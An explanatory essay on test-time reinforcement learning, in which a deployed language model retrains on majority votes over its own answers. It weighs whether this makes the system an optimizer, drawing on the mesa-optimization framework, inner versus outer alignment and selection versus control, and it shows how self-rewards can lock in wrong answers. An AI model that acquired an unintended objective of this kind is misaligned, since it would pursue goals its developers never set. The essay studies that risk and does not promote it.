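# Does a Model That Trains Itself on Its Own Rewards in Deployment Become an Optimizing Agent?

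## What happens when a model trains itself on its own rewards while in use?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally finish training before releasing the model, but test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) continues it afterwards. The model is given new problems without an answer key and writes many answers to each. A program around the model, called the update loop, scores the answers and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called a self-generated reward because it comes from the model's own outputs, and nothing outside the model checks whether they are correct.

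Writers on AI risk distinguish systems that were shaped by a search process from systems that search for ways to score well on some objective, and they usually worry more about the second kind. A language model with fixed weights is the product of a search. If a model keeps training while people use it, a search is also running inside the deployed system, or at least beside it, and it is not obvious whether that makes the whole system an optimizing agent.

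### How a model learns from rewards

A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the model does something useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) defines learning as a model updating its weights. The first stage of training teaches the model to predict text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. The designers attach a number, called the reward, to each action.

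*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a small example. The Tab model in Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A policy that maximizes reward will therefore show suggestions only when *p* is above 25%, even though the designers never wrote that threshold into the model.

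The policy gradient is the standard way of moving the weights toward higher reward. The policy acts with some randomness, the training program records which actions earned what, and the update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Write θ for the weights, π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) for the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, *R* for the reward and *J* for the average reward. Then

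$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of log π makes action *a* more probable. The reward sets the size of the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction. This rule holds only for actions sampled from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of sampling new actions, scoring them and updating the weights.

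In ordinary training the reward comes from outside the model. People rate the model's answers, a program compares them with an answer key, or an external verifier (a check the model does not control, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite) accepts or rejects them. When training ends, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one moment, tests it and releases it. The released model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while people use it. Transformer notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. In October 2026, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* pointed out that developers' safety testing before release depends on this sequence of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy.

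### One round of TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) set out the algorithm. A new problem has no label from which to compute a reward, so TTRL uses majority voting as the training signal. Engineers already used majority voting to get better results from frozen models, by asking the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer.

1. Sample 64 answers to a problem from the current model.
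2. Extract the final result from each, and take the most common one as a stand-in for the correct label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that agrees with the stand-in and 0 to every answer that does not.
4. Update the weights, using 32 of the 64 answers to save computation.
5. Repeat with the changed model.

Write *x* for the problem, *y* for a sampled answer, *y*\* for the majority answer and *r* for the reward. The objective is

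$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(y, y^*)\right]$$

and the update rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(y, y^*)\right]$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It is easy to overlook that *y*\* is not a fixed property of the problem. Within one round the update treats the majority answer as a given label. But the loop recomputes that label from fresh samples each time round, and the samples come from weights that the previous round changed, so the target can move.

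Most implementations do not feed the raw 0s and 1s into the gradient. They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, who built on TTRL a year later, give the formula, here without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*A*<sub>i</sub>, the advantage of answer *i*, takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient.

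With eight samples instead of 64, a model might answer a competition problem with 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 18, 20 and 7. The most common answer is 12, with only three votes, so the three solutions that ended in 12 get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives each of the three an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the other five about −0.77. The update then makes the full text of the three solutions, including the reasoning, more probable and the text of the other five less probable. If five of the next eight attempts end in 12, the advantages become +0.77 and −1.29. Once all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and this problem no longer changes the weights.

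The calculation is the same whether or not 12 is correct. If 12 is correct, all eight rewards match what a real answer key would have given. If the true answer is 15, the update has strengthened three wrong solutions and weakened two correct ones, and later rounds can compound the error until the model settles on the wrong answer. If the true answer is 30, which none of the eight attempts reached, the label is wrong but five of the eight rewards are still correct, because 15, 15, 18, 20 and 7 are wrong answers and received 0.

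Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on problems that the model mostly fails. In one run on a hard mathematics contest, the majority answer was at first right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards matched the true ones. The model's mistakes were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its output. The 92% match doesn't by itself show that the rewards were useful, though. When a model is nearly always wrong, a rule that gave every answer 0 would also match the true rewards most of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it.

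### What the experiments found

Zuo and colleagues ran the loop separately on four benchmarks, without the answer key, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. AIME 2024 and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-level problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. All the models were open and small compared with commercial systems; the largest had 32 billion weights. The scores below are percentages of correct answers before and after TTRL, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

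| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

In its headline result, TTRL roughly tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, but the same model got slightly worse on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so a score in the high twenties is not far above guessing, and a vote among near-guesses gives little information about which answer is correct. Weak votes cannot fully explain the decline, because Bai and colleagues report that TTRL raised the GPQA score of another small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.3 to 43.0.

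When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average accuracy of its single answers ended more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority vote. This is surprising because the model had no better teacher than its own votes. Their explanation is that the votes improve as the model improves, so later rounds train on better labels than the first. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-weight model scored close to a comparison run that trained on the same questions with the true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised the model's scores on the others, so it was not just memorizing answers.

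There are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the 1.5-billion-weight model gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems but only 16.8 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to the model knowing too little about hard problems to begin with. Its answers to the easiest problems also shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (word fragments) to 624, with a cutoff at 3,072. Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer cleanly, which is easier than learning new mathematics. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME fell from 0.8 to 0. In later tests by Bai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, a general model that had already learned to follow instructions, rose only from 10.2 to 13.3 on AIME 2024, or about one more of the exam's 30 problems.

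These experiments ran on fixed benchmarks, with no users and no incoming stream of queries. The model trained on each whole benchmark repeatedly, making 80 passes over AIME 2024, 30 over AMC and 10 over MATH-500. At 64 samples per problem in each pass, it attempted every AIME problem 5,120 times before the final measurement. Zuo and colleagues list learning from continuously arriving data as future work. "Test time" in the method's name means that the model trains on the questions it has to answer, which is a weaker claim than that it learns as people talk to it.

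### What becomes of the changed weights

A working system would also need a rule for what to do with the new weights at the end of each episode. An episode is one bounded stretch of work on a task, including any weight updates made during it. The operator can discard the updates and reload the original checkpoint, so the next user starts with the same model as the last. Or the operator can keep the updates, so each episode starts with the weights the previous one ended with.

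In the TTRL experiments, training on each benchmark started from the original model, so nothing the model learned on AIME carried over to the AMC run. Within a benchmark, the updates accumulated, so weight changes from one problem affected the model's attempts at the next.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a clearer case of discarded weight changes, though it involves a different technique. In a November experiment at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities, an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without reinforcement learning. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so gains from separate sessions did not accumulate.

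Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method for making updates that persist, which Google Research released in a blog post on October 27, 2026. The method alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, the model holds new information in short-term components. In the "sleep" phase, it stops taking input, moves that information into its long-term weights and rehearses on examples it has generated. People still set the training rules and the architecture.

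Keeping a model's updates creates problems that discarding them avoids. New learning tends to overwrite old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and *Transformer* reports that this is as hard to overcome in large language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago. Keeping updates can also make the model less efficient to run. A company can serve many users at once with one frozen model because they all share the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum essay, points out that separate weights for each user or session would lose much of that efficiency. A single set of updates for everybody keeps the efficiency, but then one person's session can change the model for strangers.

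Chatbots can already remember things without any change to their weights. Anything within a conversation sits in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, and is gone when the conversation ends. To keep information for longer, a separate program writes notes and puts them back into the context later. Coding agents similarly read instruction files at the start of each session. These methods can change what a model does a good deal. Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, contrasts such memory with that of people, whose equivalent of the weights is never frozen and who have no separate store to read from.

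### Products at the end of 2026

The closest thing to TTRL in wide use is Cursor's retraining of its models on customers' behaviour. In September 2025 its Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain wrote that releasing a new checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other providers released a new model only every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding model, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

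Those are weight updates that persist and come from deployment. Unlike in TTRL, the reward comes from outside the model, because Cursor computes it from how users respond. Cursor also tests each new checkpoint before releasing it, so at any given moment a programmer is still working with a frozen model, though it is soon replaced.

The start-up Trajectory sells a similar platform to other firms. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that the platform collects data on how well a customer's open model performs at work and automatically retrains the model. Customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. The founders compare their approach to recursive self-improvement, but say it is safer because a person keeps control of the training.

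The leading laboratories appear not to have gone even that far. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, argues that they throw away their most valuable data, because between 30% and 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into serving users and that work does almost nothing to improve the model. Mint's October column also treats self-updating models as something the laboratories have yet to release. In November, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still described fixing weights before deployment as conventional in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Companies do not publish everything they run, but as of early December 2026 there is no public evidence that any widely used product updates its weights on self-generated rewards.

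The reasons laboratories don't train their models constantly are partly guesswork. Mint's columnist suspects that only safety worries hold them back, while Downes points to the energy and computing power required. Those demands seem a weak explanation for the lack of updates that all users share, since Cursor ships several a day. Deliberate abuse is a better explanation because, as Transformer observes, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist if every piece of user feedback changed the weights. A reward that the model computes from its own answers would prevent abuse through feedback, but it would also lose what Cursor gets from its users, which is some evidence of whether the work was any good. Drawing more samples does not replace that evidence. Wang and colleagues show that extra votes make the majority answer more stable but do not correct it when it is wrong.

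## Is the updating system an optimizer or still only the product of one?

TTRL runs a training algorithm on the same questions that the model has to answer. Whether that makes the whole system an optimizer depends partly on the definition. AI alignment researchers use several, and a system can meet one but not another. Some researchers look for a search process inside the system. Others look at how well it steers events, or at whether it returns to the same result after a disturbance.

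### A search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or anything similar for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, two systems that always behave alike can still differ in whether they are optimizers.

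A bottle cap is a standard example of a system that is optimized but is not an optimizer. It reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and chose one that would hold water. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and Filan gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Filan was arguing against a simpler definition, which Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* restates: a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be with the system missing or scrambled. The cap would be an optimizer under that definition, because the water would spill without it.

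To tell whether TTRL's update loop optimizes, one has to look at what the code does, because benchmark results can't settle the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's large gain on AIME 2024 shows that the loop makes a difference, but a bottle cap also makes a difference without being an optimizer. A poor result doesn't rule out optimization either. Filan later found real optimizers that fail the simpler definition, and the same model got slightly worse on GPQA-Diamond even though the loop was searching in the same way as on AIME.

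Training algorithms meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition easily. They search through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that do better on an objective. The network that comes out need not search for anything, and an image classifier, for example, is generally in the same position as the bottle cap. But training could also produce a network that runs a search of its own, perhaps by predicting the results of several plans and choosing whichever does best on some criterion. There would then be two optimizers. The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and it works toward the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. (They chose *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, so it means one level below.)

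Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger gave the example of a network learning to solve mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. The network may have learned to head for the exit or for the arrow. It behaves the same way in those mazes in either case, and the difference shows only when somebody moves the arrow. This is one of Hubinger's main reasons for defining an optimizer by its internals.

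The argument about deployed systems also assumes that training has finished. After that, Hubinger and colleagues write, a model's direct output "no longer depends on the base objective", so if a deployed model is a mesa-optimizer, it pursues its mesa-objective. That assumption fits the usual practice of freezing a model before release, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes.

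The premise fails under TTRL because the reward from one round changes the weights that produce the next round's answers, so the model's output in deployment does depend on the base objective. The dependence is delayed, since the weights stay fixed while the model writes any single answer. The 2019 statement therefore still holds within each answer, but not across the series of answers.

The delay matters less than one might expect. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a mesa-optimizer, which can adapt to a new situation immediately, with a base optimizer, which can change the model only after the model has acted. But in the AIME runs the model attempted each problem thousands of times before the final measurement. The base optimizer always acted after the fact, and it still had plenty of time to adapt the model to the problem before the answer counted. (On AXRP, Hubinger described continued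 training as just an added feedback mechanism, but that was a point about risk and not about what counts as an optimizer.)

### Selection and control

Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), replied that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process can try any option, see how good it is and try another, and only the final choice matters. For example, a program might test many weight settings and return the best one. In control, there is a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile makes one flight, each turn affects which turns it can make later, and it can't go back and compare its path with others it might have taken.

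A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without searching. A plant does something similar on a much larger scale, with no target stored inside it. Hubinger and colleagues count neither as an optimizer, although Demski finds it natural to think of a plant as somewhat agent-like. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, and also a selector because it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski thinks the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

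The contrast between offline and online algorithms is the most successful of the ways Demski considers to sharpen the distinction. When people use an algorithm offline, they care only about the end result, so it doesn't matter if gradient descent runs for millions of steps before it produces anything useful. When they use it online, they care about every outcome along the way. Demski gives an example close to TTRL, in which the owner of a website wouldn't want to train a neural network by gradient descent in the live code that serves users, because gradient descent can make a network much worse for a while before it makes it better.

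Zuo and colleagues call TTRL "online" because the votes come from the current model rather than the original. Demski uses the word differently, and in his sense their experiments were offline, since nobody relied on the thousands of answers the model gave during training.

TTRL also differs from selection as Demski describes it, where how good an option is normally doesn't depend on what the search has already tried. Demski mentions that someone could disrupt a search by making its objective depend on the search's own choices, but sets this aside as an uninteresting oddity. TTRL has such an objective, because its rewards depend on a majority label that can change as the weights do. Suppose the model is split between 12 and 15 on some problem. An answer of 15 will earn a reward of 1 if earlier updates have pushed the model toward 15, and 0 if they have pushed it toward 12.

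### Coming back to the same target

Some alignment researchers prefer to define optimization by a system's behavior rather than its internals. Under this definition, a system is optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of end states, and still gets there when disturbed along the way. Mathematicians call such a set of end states an attractor.

An old method for finding the square root of 2 recovers from disturbances. It takes a guess, divides 2 by the guess, and averages the two numbers. Starting from 1, it goes to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. If someone overwrites the guess with 10, the method goes to 5.1, 2.75, 1.74 and 1.44, and two steps later it is back at 1.4142. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't recover, because a nudge to one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't meet the standard either, because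 a drop of water that gets out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

This definition suits plants and other things with no obvious part that does the optimizing. It also makes optimization a matter of degree, because some systems recover from many kinds of disturbance and others from only a few. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which end states count as the target, and a loose enough choice would count many ordinary things as optimizers, such as a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting point.

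### One checkpoint in three set-ups

A single checkpoint of a language model can be used in three ways. It can answer a problem once with frozen weights. It can answer the problem 64 times, still with frozen weights, and a program then returns the most common answer. Or the TTRL loop can update the model's weights as the model works.

| Set-up | Internal search for a high score | Selection or control | Return to the same target |
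|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, one answer | Not by design, though the network may have learned to search | Control, over its own text | Sometimes, within the text; never in the weights |
| Frozen, majority vote over 64 answers | Yes, but a very small search | Selection, in one round | Partly: the count can absorb a few altered answers |
| Updating by TTRL | Yes, if the system includes the update loop | Selection on a fixed benchmark; more like control in live service | Back to agreement, but not always to the same answer |

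When the frozen model answers once, the set-up includes no explicit search procedure. The network gives probabilities for the next word, a program uses them to pick a word, and the process repeats. Training may still have taught the network to search internally. A model that writes out several approaches to a problem, checks them and keeps the best is doing something close to a search in its written output. Hubinger and colleagues warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because researchers could see little of what happens inside a network and had no precise general definition to apply.

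Writing an answer is a control problem in Demski's sense, because the model produces one text and each sentence limits what can sensibly follow. If someone changes a number halfway through the reasoning, the model may notice and correct it, or it may carry the error through to the end. Damage to the weights is permanent, because nothing in this set-up updates them.

Taken literally, the majority vote is a search for answers that score high on an explicitly represented objective, but it is a very weak search. A program gathers 64 candidate answers, scores each by the number of answers that match it, and returns the highest scorer. Hubinger and colleagues measure the power of a search by how many times it can halve the space of options. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, the model gave its most frequent answer about one time in six, so a vote that reliably returned that answer would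 achieve log₂(6), or about 2.6, halvings.

The wording of the definition doesn't exclude majority voting, though it is reasonable to see counting votes as more like averaging the readings of 64 thermometers than like searching. Engineers have taken majority votes over the outputs of frozen models for years without producing anything that people would call an agent. So if the vote already counts as an optimizer, that label alone isn't a reason to worry about TTRL, and any concern has to rest on how large the search is and what it changes.

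TTRL goes much further in both respects. The vote picks from 64 finished answers, whereas the update loop moves step by step through the possible settings of billions of weights. Demski calls a one-round filter the most basic kind of selection and cites natural selection as an example of how much more powerful it becomes when repeated. Consistent with this, the trained model's single answers beat the original model's votes in the AMC run and, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on every benchmark in the comparison.

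The same TTRL code could be selection or control, depending on what people do with the answers. On a fixed benchmark, bad answers along the way only waste computing time. In a live service that kept its updates, each answer would go to a user, the problems would change from week to week, and an update on one person's question would affect the next person's answers.

The result of the return test depends on what we take the target to be. In the competition problem, 12 got three votes out of eight and 15 got two, so the loop trains the model toward 12. If a small disturbance to the weights turns one of the 12s into a 15, then 15 becomes the most common answer and the loop trains the model toward that instead. The system has failed to recover, like the billiard balls, if the target is "the model answers 12", but it has recovered, like the square-root method, if the target is "the model agrees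 with itself". A loop that used an answer key would recover in both senses, because the disturbance would not change the key.

Even the return to agreement does not always happen. Zuo and colleagues describe failed runs on AIME 2024 in which they had chosen the wrong sampling temperature (a setting for how varied the answers are) or batch size, and the model's output stayed scattered to the end.

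### Where the system ends

The TTRL row of the table depends on counting the update loop as part of the system. One could object that the update code does the optimizing and the network is only what it modifies, as in ordinary training, where nobody thinks a network becomes an optimizer just because it is being trained.

Several facts support the reply. The update loop is a separate program, and if the operator switches it off, a frozen model remains. The network doesn't have to represent the reward, because the code computes it. The code is also a fairly standard part. When Zuo and colleagues replaced GRPO with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and PRIME, the accuracy curves on MATH-500 stayed close together.

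But if the choice of algorithm hardly matters, the outcome must depend mostly on what stayed the same, which includes the network and its votes. When a developer trains on an answer key, the objective exists apart from the network. TTRL has no such separate objective, because the network produces the candidate answers and its votes decide which ones count as right. The network therefore supplies the standard for scoring answers as well as the weights that the algorithm changes.

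In the strongest chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, programmers wrote the search by hand and a network learned the heuristics that guide it. They count the combination as an optimizer, even though the network alone might not be one. They also describe a more general design, hard-coded optimization, in which the learned part supplies the objective and the programmers supply the search. TTRL is close to that design, so anyone who counts the chess program together with its search code should probably count the TTRL system together with its update code. The comparison isn't perfect, because TTRL changes the network, while a chess program's search leaves it unchanged during play.

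Insisting on a single boundary may be a mistake. A tree regrows after losing a branch, and it would be pointless to ask which part of it optimizes and which part is optimized. For TTRL, the sensible boundary depends on what one wants to know. Someone asking whether the network would still contain a search if copied onto another machine should look at the network alone, but someone predicting how the service will answer next month has to include the loop. People who use a deployed system deal with the network and the loop together, so the wider boundary seems better for most practical purposes.

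A dispute about continual learning, or learning after release, bears on how much we can tell from the network alone. Some researchers think that text in the context window can't replace changes to the weights over the long run, because a frozen network must reinterpret all the new material, in a limited number of steps, each time it produces a word. They imagine training a model on text that contains no linear algebra, then giving it a textbook on the subject. They predict that it wouldn't be able to develop the subject further, however many notes it made. Others answer that a model could learn to write explanations that its later steps can build on. Nobody seems to have run the experiment.

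If the sceptics are right, the boundary reply gains some support, because the learning comes from the update code and not from anything the network has learned to do. But it would also follow that examining the network on the first day reveals little about what the system becomes after millions of updates, and that the only practical way to find out is to run them. TTRL raises this problem only mildly so far, because it seems mainly to strengthen abilities the model already has.

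### Why the update loop is not a mesa-optimizer

An optimizer that runs during deployment may sound like what Hubinger and colleagues were warning about, but it isn't the same thing. A mesa-optimizer is a product of training. Programmers wrote TTRL's update loop, and anyone can read its objective in a few lines of code. It is a base optimizer that keeps running after release. (A model that wrote its own training examples or update instructions would blur the line.)

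In the RL² experiment, Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on many different tasks. They reported that the finished network did reinforcement learning of its own, getting better at a new task while its weights stayed fixed. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues regarded this kind of work as the nearest thing to a mesa-optimizer in existing research. RL² resembles TTRL in that both improve at a new problem as they make more attempts, but in RL² the learning takes place in the network's internal activity, and the network acquired this way of learning during training. Some researchers doubt that even RL² needs to be described as an optimizer. A network that has learned to try each option and stick with the best may simply have a good policy for that kind of task.

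The distinction matters because the two kinds of optimizer can go wrong in different ways. A mesa-optimizer may have a different objective from the one the programmers wrote, which Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem. TTRL's loop has a known objective, but it may be a poor choice because the programmers wanted correct answers and reward agreement, which is an outer alignment problem. A single system could have both problems if the network inside the loop had also learned to search toward some goal of its own.

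Another term from the alignment literature, the steered optimizer, describes TTRL more closely. A steered optimizer has two layers. Programmers write the inner layer, which learns, models the world, plans and acts in one long run. The outer layer monitors it and sends it rewards or other signals, and the inner layer forms goals in response. On one view, the human brain works roughly like this, with regions below the cortex sending rewards to the neocortex, which does the planning. For example, a child who enjoys a first swimming lesson soon starts planning the next one in response to the reward.

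TTRL has live rewards, as a steered optimizer does. But a steered optimizer's inner layer is designed to plan, and a language model that answers mathematics problems may not be planning in the relevant sense. A steered optimizer's outer layer also has its own standard for giving rewards, whereas TTRL's loop only counts the model's votes. The term would fit better if the model were already an agent, roughly a system that picks actions for their effects on the world, and if the rewards came from outside the model. Cursor's Composer, which learns from its users' reactions, is closer to that than TTRL is.

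A running update loop could still make it more or less likely that the network becomes a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training will favour a network that searches for itself. Suppose the network will meet *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has a total amount of optimization power *P* to spend. It can spend some of it on building a network that does an amount *x* of searching in each situation, at a cost of *f*(*x*), and it has to spread the rest over all *N* situations. The best choice of *x* is

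$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same, so it becomes better to let the network do more of the searching. This is the reason to expect mesa-optimizers in systems that must handle very varied tasks.

TTRL adds a source of optimization power that the formula leaves out. If the update loop applies an amount *Q* to *n* problems, each problem gets a further *Q*/*n*, and *n* can be small (it was 30 for AIME 2024). Since *Q*/*n* doesn't contain *x*, adding it to the formula doesn't change the best value of *x*. According to the formula, then, the loop doesn't push training toward a network that searches less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, however, that hard-coded optimization might reduce the benefit of a learned search. It would if each extra bit of searching helped less than the last, or if the loop and the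 network had to share the same computing budget, and both seem likely in practice.

Keeping the updates might have the opposite effect. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to run a complex search more easily if it can save information and return to it later. They mention a network that stores information from one episode to the next, a design they called completely hypothetical in 2019. An update loop that keeps its changes gives the network a store of that kind, though a crude one, because the reward determines what goes in. No one appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

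### If the operator discards the updates

If the operator reloads the original checkpoint after each episode, that doesn't change whether the system counts as an optimizer during the episode under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A chess program that discards its calculations after each move was still searching while it made them, and TTRL's weight updates would be temporary in the same way. The premise that fails during an episode does hold between episodes, because only the original checkpoint remains. That checkpoint is an optimized system in the same sense as before, and the next user's answers don't depend on any reward from the last user's session.

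Whether the operator keeps the updates matters more under Demski's distinction between selection and control. If the operator discards them, only the final answer counts and the process is selection. If the operator keeps them, every update has consequences for later users, which is typical of control. Demski admits that the boundary isn't clean. Evolution is plainly a selection process, but it runs live and can't be rewound. A TTRL service that kept its updates would be in much the same position as evolution.

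Discarding the updates also shows that being an optimizer is different from being a continual learner, though people tend to conflate the two. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. By that standard, TTRL with a reset after every episode is an optimizer but not a continual learner. The same essay counts a frozen model that learns effectively from a very long context as a weaker sort of continual learner, and such a model needn't have an update loop.

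On the return test, the reset works against the loop. During an episode the loop moves the model toward agreement with itself, but the operator restores the starting weights at the end, so the agreement can't build up over many episodes. The published experiments fall between the two policies, since Zuo and colleagues reset the weights only between benchmarks. An operator who reloaded the checkpoint every night would be doing something similar, because each update would affect people who used the model later that day but would be gone by morning.

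## What does a reward drawn from the model's own answers push it toward?

TTRL's update loop trains the model to give its most common answer to a problem more often. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out what this does to a model trained on a single problem. Several of them also designed TTRL, which makes their rather negative conclusions more credible.

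### One problem on its own

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for changing the model too much at once. Write π<sub>k</sub> for the policy at the start of round *k*, *r* for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The round then looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k\right)$$

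where *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones. The solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With TTRL's rewards of 1 and 0, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>.

Suppose β is 1, so the odds grow by a factor of about 2.72 each round. At the start, the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 30%.

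| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.30, the right answer rises to 0.93 by the same steps. Accuracy on a single sampled answer would rise from 40% before training to 93% after. That would look like a large gain in skill, although the right answer was already the model's most common one.

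A benchmark mixes the two cases. Suppose the right answer starts ahead on 70 of 100 such problems and the wrong one starts ahead on the other 30. After three rounds, average accuracy rises from 37% to 66%, but accuracy on the problems where the wrong answer led falls from 30% to 3.5%. Further training can't raise the average past 70%, which the original model would have scored by majority vote.

He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Each round of real training takes only a small step toward the formula's solution, so the probability moves in the same direction but more slowly. The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of different texts that end in the same answer, so a sound derivation doesn't become more likely relative to a lucky guess.

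Each round's penalty measures change from the latest policy, so it doesn't stop this process. If it always measured change from the original model, the wrong answer in the table would stop at 0.64. In practice, tuning has only delayed the decline. He et al. varied the penalty, the sampling temperature, the batch size and the number of samples, and the model eventually got worse under nearly all settings.

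They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, replacing the vote with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### A target that moves

The derivation assumes a fixed majority answer, but TTRL's label can change between rounds. The gradient has no term for how an update will affect the next vote, so the loop doesn't optimize for future agreement. Agreement grows because an answer that wins one vote becomes slightly more likely to win the next.

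Luck in the early votes can therefore affect which answer wins. In the example above, with 64 samples and no other popular answer, the right answer would beat the wrong one in about one vote in six. If that happened in the first round, the formula would raise the right answer's probability to 0.54 and cut the wrong one's to 0.26, and the right answer would probably go on to win. Real updates are much smaller, so the right answer usually needs a run of lucky votes and has to start close behind the wrong one.

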